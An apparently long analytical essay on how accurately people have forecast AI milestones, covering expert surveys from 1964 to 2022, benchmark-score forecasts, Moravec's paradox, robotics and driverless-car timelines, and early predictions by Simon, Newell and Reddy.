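Software made a large difference even in chess. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer. While preparing for a match planned for 2001, Kramnik went through the games from Deep Blue's 1997 win with the program Fritz running on his laptop, and was shocked to find Fritz "simply playing better than Deep Blue". Deep Blue needed enormous speed partly because nobody had yet written such programs.

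In Go, computing power explains only about half the variation, which is consistent with the importance of Monte Carlo tree search, the method that made faster processors useful. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Better chips account for a factor of 100, and more processors for the remaining factor of 75. Better chips would therefore not have been enough without a company willing to pay for so many of them.

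A lack of computing power explains the delay in chess better than a lack of data. Translation, speech recognition and object recognition needed both, because their programs learned from text, recordings and photographs made by people, and training on so much material took fast processors. In Go, computing power could also replace some of the data, since AlphaGo learned partly from games it played against itself.

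## How often milestones came earlier or later than predicted

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, partly because people sometimes misquote them. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and Muehlhauser found other errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A fairer test uses lists of forecasts written down before anyone knew the outcomes, so nobody could later drop the dull ones.

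Lists of predicted AI milestones go back to 1964, and the pattern of errors differs by period. Early experts expected AI too soon. Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted milestones too early about as often as too late. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated how well language models would soon do on tests. The evidence for these three findings varies in quality, and each finding depends partly on what the organisers chose to ask.

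### Expert panels in 1964 and 1973

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an experiment with the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In this method, experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Six panels went through four rounds, about two months apart. Of the 82 participants, 42 were RAND staff or consultants.

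For each event, the experts gave the year by which it had an even chance of happening. Two panels, on science and automation, considered events we would now call AI. Gordon and Helmer give the median date for some events and list the rest in date order, so an event's neighbours in the list show roughly when the panel expected it. The table measures each error against the year in the third column.

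| Event | Median forecast | What happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators (science panel) | Between 1971 and about 1975 | METEO translated weather bulletins from 1977; Google launched its statistical translation service for general text in 2006 | +2 to +6, or +31 to +35 |
| Language translator with correct grammar (automation panel) | Between 1974 and 1979 | Google's neural translation, 2016 | +37 to +42 |
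| Widespread automatic decision-making in management | 1979 | Gradual, with no clear date | – |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Between 1979 and 1990 | Gradual, with no clear date | – |
| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | Models that can read such tests, including diagrams, appeared in the 2020s | At least +30 |

Two rows list no forecast error because the events have no clear date. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that would develop gradually.

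The IQ forecast is easier to judge. It was the source of the prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which Muehlhauser thought too vague to judge, but the panel's actual question was much clearer. The machine had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, and score above 150. Three-quarters of the respondents gave it at least an even chance by 2000, and no machine came close by then. Respondents on several panels also gave a date by which they were 90 percent confident of an event, typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds date. If the IQ question followed that pattern, the panel was 90 percent confident of having such a machine by about 2011.

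Further discussion increased the panel's agreement but not its accuracy. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, with a median of 1995. Gordon and Helmer then clarified the question, and in the fourth round the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000, with a median of 1990, so it no longer reached the 2020s.

The RAND experts underestimated how quickly the world's population would grow. Bauman notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that they predicted 8 billion people by 2100, a level the world had nearly reached about 80 years earlier. Their errors about AI were therefore not just part of a general habit of expecting change too soon.

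However, the science panel's method of choosing events made optimism easier to detect than pessimism. Gordon and Helmer asked its members to name inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. An invention the members considered impossible would not make the list, even if someone built it ten years later.

Specialists had become more cautious by the early 1970s. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, judged that machines were "still remote" from thought as complex as a person's. They ran a Delphi study in which AI experts gave separate dates for prototypes and commercial versions of possible AI products. This distinction resembles the one between rules A1 and A3, since a prototype shows that something can be done while a commercial product has to work for its customers. In a 1972 survey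 of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 percent expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years.

There is strong evidence that early AI pioneers were too optimistic, including the first forecasts for chess, translation, object recognition and conversation, and the RAND panels. But it does not show that the whole field shared their optimism, and popular accounts exaggerate some of the pioneers' claims. Herbert Simon, for instance, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But he added that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face.

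### The 2016 survey of 32 tasks

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI, and 352 replied. The tasks included transcribing speech in varied accents, writing a high-school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. For some questions, researchers gave the year in which a task would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being feasible. For others, they gave the chance that it would be feasible by a given year.

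In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared respondents' median forecasts with what machines could do by 2023. He counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later. Respondents had been 90 percent sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not. He found no other outcome outside their 90 percent range.

The dates in Alexander's own table suggest that at least seven tasks were late. Sorting long lists of numbers and answering simple factual questions each arrived a year after their median dates. Five other tasks had passed their dates without arriving: telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. The split between early and late is still close to even.

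Despite this balance, respondents were poor at predicting which tasks machines would master first. Nine of the 32 tasks had median predicted dates up to the end of 2022. Machines had mastered ten by then, according to the same table, so the total was close, but only four of the ten were among the nine predicted.

In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) formally compared the number of tasks that machines had achieved by 1 January 2022 with the number expected by then. They did this for the 2016 group and for a new group surveyed in 2019. The expected number is the sum of the tasks' probabilities, so three tasks with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent give an expected number of one.

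| Survey group | Expected number | 95 percent range | Achieved, by Zhang and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the test is weak, because the 2016 group would have passed with anywhere from one to seven successes. The count may also be unfair to this group, because its members predicted when tasks would be feasible, while Zhang and colleagues counted only tasks that someone had publicly achieved.

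### Disputes over what counts as done

Zhang and colleagues counted two successes for the 2016 group, poker and Atari games. Alexander had counted four by the same date, but only poker was on both lists. His other three were sorting unfamiliar objects into groups, writing simple Python programs and making a 3D model from a video. His total almost exactly matches the expected 3.92, if both counts cover the same tasks.

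Alexander also scores two of the tasks inconsistently. He counts transcribing speech in varied accents and building a 3D model from a video as achieved when he scores the 2016 survey, but as not yet achieved when he scores a later survey that repeats the same questions. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Task in the 2016 survey | One scoring | Error in years | Other scoring | Error in years |
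|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Zhang and colleagues: forecast mid-2021, achieved 2019 | −2 | Alexander: forecast 2019, achieved 2019 | 0 |
| Atari games | Zhang and colleagues: forecast late 2033, achieved 2020 | −13 | Alexander: forecast 2026, not achieved by 2023 | Open |
| Transcribing varied accents | Alexander, first table: forecast 2026, achieved 2022 | −4 | Alexander, later table: not achieved by 2023 | Open |
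| 3D model from a video | Alexander, first table: forecast 2026, achieved 2021 | −5 | Alexander, later table: not achieved by 2023 | Open |

If machines did not actually achieve the last two tasks, the number of early arrivals in the 2016 survey falls from six to four, and the survey's predictions look slightly too optimistic rather than balanced.

Scorers can disagree even when nobody disputes the event, as happened with poker. In July 2019 Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, a program that had beaten top players at Texas hold 'em. All three people who judged the survey's milestones agreed that Pluribus was good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although it had not entered. The scorers' forecast dates differ by about two years, probably because they combined the survey answers differently. Alexander used the survey's published medians. Zhang and colleagues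 fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's answers, then took the median of each of the two numbers that define the curve.

The scorers also disagree about what counts as reaching the Atari milestone. DeepMind's program Agent57 beat a standard human benchmark on the games in 2020, but Alexander's version of the task requires beating the best human players.

Respondents' answers depended on how the question was worded. People asked when one image-sorting task would have a 50 percent chance of success chose 2020. Others, asked for the chance of success by 2026, said 50 percent, which put the forecast six years later.

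The claim that researchers in 2016 were roughly calibrated therefore has moderate support across the whole list but little for individual tasks, since both the forecast and the achievement date can move by several years. Alexander's scoring stops in 2023, and machines may since have mastered tasks that he marked as unmet. By the end of 2026, the median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks will have passed, so a much more complete count is now possible.

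### The surveys of 2019 and 2022

The people Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 expected faster progress than the 2016 group, giving earlier dates for 13 of 18 repeated tasks. Their forecasts were 29.3 years earlier for doing well in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and 24.7 years earlier for writing a bestselling novel. These are real changes of opinion, because the 2019 survey asked when someone would publicly achieve each task, which can't happen before the task is feasible.

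But the new forecasts could still be badly wrong about events only months away. The 2019 group's median date for mastering Atari games was 2024. Machines reached that goal five or six months after the survey, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Grace repeated the 2016 survey with the same questions in summer 2022. By Alexander's count, nine tasks came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of being achieved so soon.

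No task could have been late when Alexander wrote in 2023, because the earliest median date was 2024. The absence of late arrivals is therefore uninformative. This is an example of right truncation, the distortion that arises when recently set goals can appear among the successes only if machines met them quickly.

Three of the nine were also not really forecasts, because machines had already learned to play poker, group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python programs before the survey began. Respondents still gave median dates of 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two. Questions about things that had already happened may have confused them, or they may not have followed research outside their own specialities.

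The other six are better evidence. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, achieved five of them. The median respondent had expected these five to take between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected machines to master the tasks correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship).

Alexander suspects that respondents named a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the date of the survey. If machines master a task in 2023, someone who always says "six years" will be off by one year in 2016 and by five years in 2022. The forecasts for Angry Birds fit this idea, moving from 2020 in the 2016 survey to late 2022 in the 2019 survey and 2024 in the 2022 survey.

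For the full list, the median predicted date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would have moved six years if respondents had predicted the same wait both times, and not at all if they had kept their original dates. The actual shift was about halfway between the two, which suggests that some of the 2016 group's success was luck.

### Forecasts of test scores

Test scores leave much less room for argument about whether a milestone has been reached. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which forecasters at the company Hypermind predicted what the best scores on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, would be a year later. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes them as superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and guessing scores about 25 percent.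 MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests.

| Benchmark | Best score when the forecasts began, percent | Forecast for June 2022, percent | Actual score in June 2022, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44 | 57 | 68 |
| MATH | About 7 | About 13 | 50 |

Progress on MMLU was nearly twice what the forecasters expected. Progress on MATH was about seven times what they expected, and they had considered even a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues would have expected even slower progress than he did.

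The next year he did much better. For July 2023, he assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores on each test. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, where the 50th would match his central guess exactly. Progress was therefore slightly slower than he expected on MATH and somewhat faster on MMLU.

The MATH error was large partly because the starting score was low. If the best score had stayed at 7 percent, a forecast of 13 percent would have been only six points too high, but it could have been up to 87 points too low. Researchers tend to introduce benchmarks while machines still do badly on them, so forecasts for new benchmarks have much more room to be too low than too high. This exaggerates the average error, but it doesn't explain why the forecasters were so confident that the score would stay below 20 percent.

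In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists, as part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the AI specialists' was 2030. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold-medal score. The milestone therefore came 10 years earlier than the superforecasters' median and 5 years earlier than the specialists'.

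The Olympiad result also makes the 2016 survey's median date of 2051 for the Putnam look far too late, although the two contests differ. The median date in the 2022 survey was already down to 2027.

Steinhardt thought the specialists in the tournament had predicted progress on MATH and MMLU reasonably well, while the superforecasters had again underestimated it. Knowledge of the field was apparently more useful here than general forecasting experience, but the specialists did not always trust that knowledge. Readers of Planned Obsolescence pointed out that the specialists first gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters for the cost of the largest AI training run in 2030, then lowered them after discussion. The two groups ended with estimates of about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. As with RAND's IQ machine, discussion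 brought the estimates closer together but did not necessarily make them more accurate.

There is good evidence that most forecasts from 2021 and 2022 underestimated progress on language-model tests. Both superforecasters and researchers made large errors. These errors are not independent, though, because the same rapid improvement in language models affected nearly every question. Steinhardt's better forecasts for 2023 show that people could learn from the surprise, so we can't assume that every later forecast is too low by a similar amount.

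### Different questions, different biases

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus shows that the choice of questions can lead to almost any verdict on whether milestones came earlier or later than predicted. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019, with questions that ran from six months to more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had a clear answer by June 2023.

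Forecasters gave a probability for each possible value, such as each score on a test. Prieto checked where the true value fell within each forecast. If forecasters have no bias, true values should fall in the lower half of their forecasts about as often as in the upper half. If they underestimate progress, too many will fall near the top.

Over all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias. This was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out:

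| Kind of question | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Progress underestimated |
| Computing power | Progress overestimated |
| Number of research papers | Growth overestimated |
| Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, but consistent with no bias |

A tournament with more benchmark questions would therefore have suggested that people underestimate AI, while more questions about papers would have suggested the opposite. The mix of questions also affects the results of Grace's surveys, in which language tasks tended to come earlier than predicted and games and physical tasks later.

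Some questions also had little to do with AI progress. Prieto notes that one measure of computing power covered supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulations, and that the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. If we drop those questions, much of the evidence of overestimation disappears. The benchmark results are more relevant, but they may exaggerate progress in practical use, since a system can improve quickly on a well-defined test while its effect on ordinary work lags behind.

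The forecasts were not very good. About 70 percent beat a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Their average score was 0.70, on a scale where such a forecast scores zero. Similar questions across the site averaged 2.17, even though the tournament offered prize money. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those for less than a year. But 42 questions had no clear answer yet, and most of the rest had closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The tournament therefore provides little evidence of how well people forecast AI several years ahead, or of whether they have adjusted to the faster progress since those releases.

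## Which kinds of task came early and which came late

In the 2016 survey, AI researchers expected machines to fold laundry by mid-2021 and to write high-school history essays in 2023. Machines met the date for essays but missed the one for laundry. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

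Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He argued that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement hold a billion years of experience, and work so well and so unconsciously that crossing a room feels effortless. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seems difficult mainly because we do it badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chess, arguing that people are generally bad at it and that playing much better takes relatively little computation.

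Moravec expected perception and movement to come within reach of machines. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful within a decade, which should make reptile-like senses and movement possible. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. "Reptile-like" is too vague to score, but the general claim can be tested. If Moravec's paradox is a guide to timing, perceptual and physical milestones should take longer than symbolic ones, and their forecast errors should be larger and more often positive.

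### Six milestones and 32 survey tasks

The six main milestones do not show this pattern. The two perceptual milestones, naming objects and transcribing speech, took 49 and 65 years from the first published goal to matching people in a test. The two board games took 52 and 51 years, and the two language milestones took 70 and 75. The first forecast was 39 years too early for object recognition, compared with 30 for chess and 60 for translation. However, none of the six requires a machine to move anything.

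The 2016 survey included physical tasks. The table sorts the survey's 32 tasks by kind, using the dates and outcomes in Alexander's tables. "Overdue" means the median forecast date had passed by 2023 and AI had not yet done the task. The last column shows how far the typical forecast date moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and a plus sign means it moved later.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Achieved by 2023 | Overdue in 2023 | Median change in forecast date, years |
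|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and answering questions | 10 | 5 | 1 | +3 |
| Perception and speech | 5 | 3 (two disputed) | 0 | +1 |
| Mathematics, programming and science | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Games | 7 | 1 | 3 | +6 |
| Music | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Physical tasks | 3 | 0 | 1 | +5.5 |

The physical tasks were folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set and beating the best runners over 5 kilometres. Their record fits Moravec's paradox, but there are only three of them. Perception tasks did better than the paradox suggests, at least under Alexander's more generous scoring. Games did worst, although Moravec used a game as his example of something easy for computers. Some of the games are hard to classify, since Angry Birds, for instance, requires an intuitive sense of how objects fall and collide.

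Researchers did not account for the paradox in their 2016 forecasts, since they expected AI to handle laundry before essays. By 2022 they had pushed their forecast dates for laundry and running back by about six years and brought those for the two hardest mathematics tasks forward by 24 and 29 years. The 2025 Olympiad results support the earlier dates for mathematics.

### Self-driving cars

Driving combines perception with movement, and most adults find it easy. In March 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered $1 million to the first team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course of more than 140 miles. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and in November 2007 six finished a course through mock city streets with traffic. The wait from the first formal test to a credible demonstration in traffic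 (P3 to A1) was three years, shorter than for any of the six main milestones.

Public service took much longer. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

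Opening a service in one city is a lower bar than the one Zhang and colleagues set in their 2019 survey. They asked when a vehicle would drive more safely and efficiently than the median person across a wide range of conditions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* estimates that driverless cars provided 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Waymo has grown quickly since then, reporting more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. The article's forecaster, Dan Mayland, predicted that the share would roughly double every year, reaching 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3 percent in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland thought his forecast was lower because he gave more weight to physical barriers and to regulation,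 which companies have to deal with city by city.

Autonomous driving was demonstrated quickly, but at least 13 more years passed before the public could use it. Non-physical tasks can have a similar gap. Eight years after Microsoft claimed human parity in machine translation, the technology still does not match professionals across languages and kinds of text.

### Laundry, assembly and running

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test of robots outside the laboratory. The test ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026 and covered eight AI systems on real robots in places such as homes, offices and factories. Five were models built to control robots, and three were general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra.

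In one part of the study, local staff invented the tasks, and the systems received no training for them. No system succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any category, such as stacking things or handling cloth. The success rate was 30.7 percent on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but only 0.4 percent on those rated 9 or 10.

In the other part, the five robot-control models received 100 demonstrations of each task. The best one succeeded 93.6 percent of the time on a two-armed robot, whose tasks included sweeping with a dustpan and stacking cups. On a humanoid robot, all five models failed every one of their 625 trials. In towel folding, even the best model met only a quarter of the criteria for progress on average. Some of the researchers had helped build MolmoAct2, one of the models they tested, which is a reason for caution about the rankings but would not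 explain why every system did badly.

Cloth seems to be unusually difficult. In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), a simulated test, four leading general-purpose models succeeded at 74 percent of screwing and twisting tasks but only 36 percent of cloth tasks. All four failed to fold a towel in half. The two strongest beat the other two by 35 to 38 percentage points on assembly, tool use and moving objects but by only 3 points on cloth, so improvements in general models are helping much less with cloth.

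Developers' own laundry tests can use an easier standard than the survey did. *π0.7* (2026), which describes a robot-control model, counts a shirt as a success if the robot folds it neatly and stacks it. The survey required a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans. The survey's LEGO task was similarly demanding, because the robot had to assemble any set from the instructions, though it could use specialised hardware. Good results on simulated screws do not show that a robot can assemble any LEGO set.

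Running is the exception. The winner of Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025 took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later, according to the organisers, a robot built by the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, which would also beat the human record. The survey asked about the feasibility of a robot beating the best runners over 5 kilometres. Although the half-marathon was not such a race, the Honor robot's time is strong evidence that this was feasible by 2026.

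The table gives the forecast errors for these physical tasks, in years.

| Forecast | Predicted year | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: public use of driverless cars | 2017 | 2020, in Phoenix | +3 |
| Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Small service began in 2025 | At least +5 |
| 2016 survey: folding laundry | 2021 | Not shown by late 2026 | At least +5 |
| 2016 survey: assembling any LEGO set | 2026 | Not shown by late 2026 | Open |
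| 2016 survey: 5-kilometre race | 2026 | 2026, judging by half-marathon pace | 0 |
| 2022 survey: 5-kilometre race | 2032 | The same | −6 |

These errors are mostly positive, as the paradox predicts, but much smaller than the errors in the first forecasts for chess and translation. The comparison favours the physical tasks, because their forecasters already had decades of robotics to learn from.

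### Did the choice of tasks create the paradox?

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology that nobody had tested the paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers concentrate on tasks where people and machines differ. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, and rarely discuss tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices.

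This selection could produce the paradox even if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. But if we discard the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 50 all fit the paradox, because each is easy for one and hard for the other. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, an earlier blog post, similarly argues that we remember the surprising cases and forget the obvious ones, and concludes that the two kinds of difficulty have little to do with each other.

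One reader gave a good reply to that post, suggesting that difficulty may have several scales and that people's abilities may cover only a narrow band of each. For example, people might find recognising objects easy at level 8 and hard at level 9, but find handling symbols easy at level 0.5 and hard at level 1.5. A machine that reached level 5 on both scales would then do all of these symbolic tasks and none of the visual ones. The paradox would hold between the two kinds of task, even though within each kind the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines. This would also explain why machines took so long to match an untrained person at recognising objects and then so quickly passed a trained one.

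Evidence from office work supports part of this reply. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compared how long computer tasks would take people with how well AI agents did on them. Of the longest tasks, 76.3 percent were hard for agents, compared with 44.4 percent of the shortest, so tasks that would take people longer tended to be harder for agents too. But only 11.1 percent of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, partly because the tasks required perception and interaction. This comparison is close to the test Narayanan wanted, but it covers only work on a computer.

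The survey's 32 tasks are also less open to his objection, because Grace's team chose them before anyone knew which would come early. Surprising outcomes could not have influenced the choice, but the team still chose tasks that interested AI researchers and that machines had not yet mastered.

Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation too. Reasoning programs did well in closed domains such as chess, which have complete rules, and badly in open ones such as law, which require common sense. He suspects that abstract reasoning can't be separated from the older abilities it depends on. Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box in the pen supports this view. Narayanan also makes the much bolder claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. Recent progress in mathematics is a reason to doubt that claim, at least where a machine can check the answers.

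### Data, safety and hardware

Other explanations, such as a lack of data, predict many of the same delays. The internet holds vast amounts of text and pictures but few records of the forces involved in folding a shirt. The improvement after 100 demonstrations in *RoboColosseum* suggests that a lack of data matters a lot, although the two parts of the study used different tasks. The humanoid's failures after the same number of demonstrations show that data for a particular task is not always enough.

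Safety also slows progress on physical tasks, because a car that makes a serious mistake may kill someone, whereas a chatbot that gives a bad answer can try again. Slow hardware also held back the two perceptual milestones, object recognition and speech recognition.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) tried to measure several explanations for Moravec's paradox separately. Three language models rated about 19,000 job tasks on four factors: how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much unspoken know-how the task needs, and whether the brain has an advantage over neural networks. Variation in performance is a proxy for how recently a skill evolved, on the theory that people differ little in old skills such as walking and a lot in recent ones such as mathematics. Management and science were rated most open to automation, and construction and maintenance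 among the least. But Schaal did not test when machines learned any of the tasks, and the language models may have repeated claims about the paradox from their training data.

Language and image generation fit Moravec's paradox poorly. Conversation is easy for people, yet it took longer than any other main milestone. Most people can easily recognise a cat but struggle to paint one well, yet machines learned to do both within about a decade. Large collections of text and pictures explain this better than the evolutionary age of the skills. The boundary between physical and other tasks is also not entirely firm. In *RoboColosseum*, general-purpose models made more progress than specialised robot-control models in 394 of 901 comparisons, and less in 265.

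### Using task type in a forecast

Using the paradox to adjust the 2016 survey's forecasts would have had mixed results. Moving physical tasks later would have improved the forecast for laundry but worsened it for running. Moving symbolic tasks earlier would have helped with mathematics but not with StarCraft. Moving perception tasks later would probably have made their forecasts worse.

The broad division into physical and symbolic tasks has mostly explained wrong forecasts after the fact. Supporters of Moravec's paradox used computer vision as a standard example until the breakthrough of 2012, then dropped it. Narrower questions look more useful, such as whether the task involves cloth, how many training examples exist and how serious a mistake would be. These questions also come largely from studying past failures, so they still need testing on new forecasts.

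Forecasters can still use the paradox as a reminder not to treat their own sense of difficulty as evidence. Mayland did this when he gave a 40 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, by 2030. His estimate was about twice the panel's median, and he reached it by reminding himself that a problem that seems extremely hard to people may be easier for a machine. He was also influenced by a DeepMind executive's claim to be close to a solution, so if he turns out to be right, it will be only partly because of the paradox.

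## Goals that were not reached or were abandoned

Estimating a typical wait from a list of achieved milestones introduces survivorship bias, because the list leaves out goals that were never reached. Suppose researchers set ten goals, meet four of them after 20 years and never meet the other six. Judging by the successes alone, the typical wait is 20 years, but a new goal of the same kind has only a 40 percent chance of ever being met.

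Raj Reddy, whose group built the speech program Harpy, argues in *Grand Challenges of AI* (2019) that prizes and deadlines speed up progress, but every prize he lists had a winner. He cites the prize for flying non-stop between New York and Paris, which Charles Lindbergh won after eight years, and the Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight, which also took eight. His list leaves out Google's Lunar XPRIZE, which expired in 2018 because no team had reached the Moon.

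The remedy is to start from lists that people wrote before they knew the outcomes, and to follow every item. Three such lists date from 1957, 1988 and 1999. In the scores below, "met" means a machine did roughly what the item described in at least one agreed test. This definition is close to rule A2. "Partly met" means a machine did a narrower version or only some of the task.

### Simon and Newell's predictions of 1957

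Herbert Simon and Allen Newell allowed ten years for each of their four predictions. The first, that a computer would be chess champion, came true 30 years late. The second was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove a mathematical theorem. The closest match Sullivan (1997) could offer, in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved in 1996. Sullivan pointed out that the program proved the theorem but did not discover it, since a person had posed the question.

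A stronger candidate came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of the company's internal systems about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, and the proof shows that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it as a solution, though "not without controversy". The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems covered by Dan Mayland's forecast for 2030.

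OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably correct, even if the paper needs more work.

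People also posed the question behind the 2026 result, so anyone who rejects the Robbins proof because people posed its question should reject this result too. But its importance is much less in doubt. The forecast error is +29 years if the Robbins proof counts and +59 years if only the 2026 result does.

The third prediction was that critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value". *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) includes extracts in which Simon suggests that machines were already close. He said that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music, and that a competent judge had found it "aesthetically interesting". It is hard to say how much better than "interesting" the music had to be. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI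 for Bach. This only partly meets the prediction, because the audience were concertgoers rather than critics.

The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, checked the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where they expected psychologists to have adopted the idea early. As late as 1969 the centre ran no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Even then, many theories were not programs, so this prediction is also only partly met.

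None of the four predictions had come true by 1967. In his 1998 exchange with Rapaport, Simon defended all four, although only the one about chess had clearly succeeded by then.

### Reddy's challenges of 1988

*Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988), an address to the field's main American society, set out challenges for the next thirty years. *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (Mani, 2021) reviewed them soon after that period ended, and counted the last one in the table as implied by the address.

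| Challenge | Mani's verdict in 2021 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World champion chess machine | Completed | Met, 1997 |
| Mathematical discovery | Minor discoveries | Met, 2026 |
| Translating telephone | Mostly done | Met by 2021 for common languages |
| Accident-avoiding car | More than halfway | Partly met |
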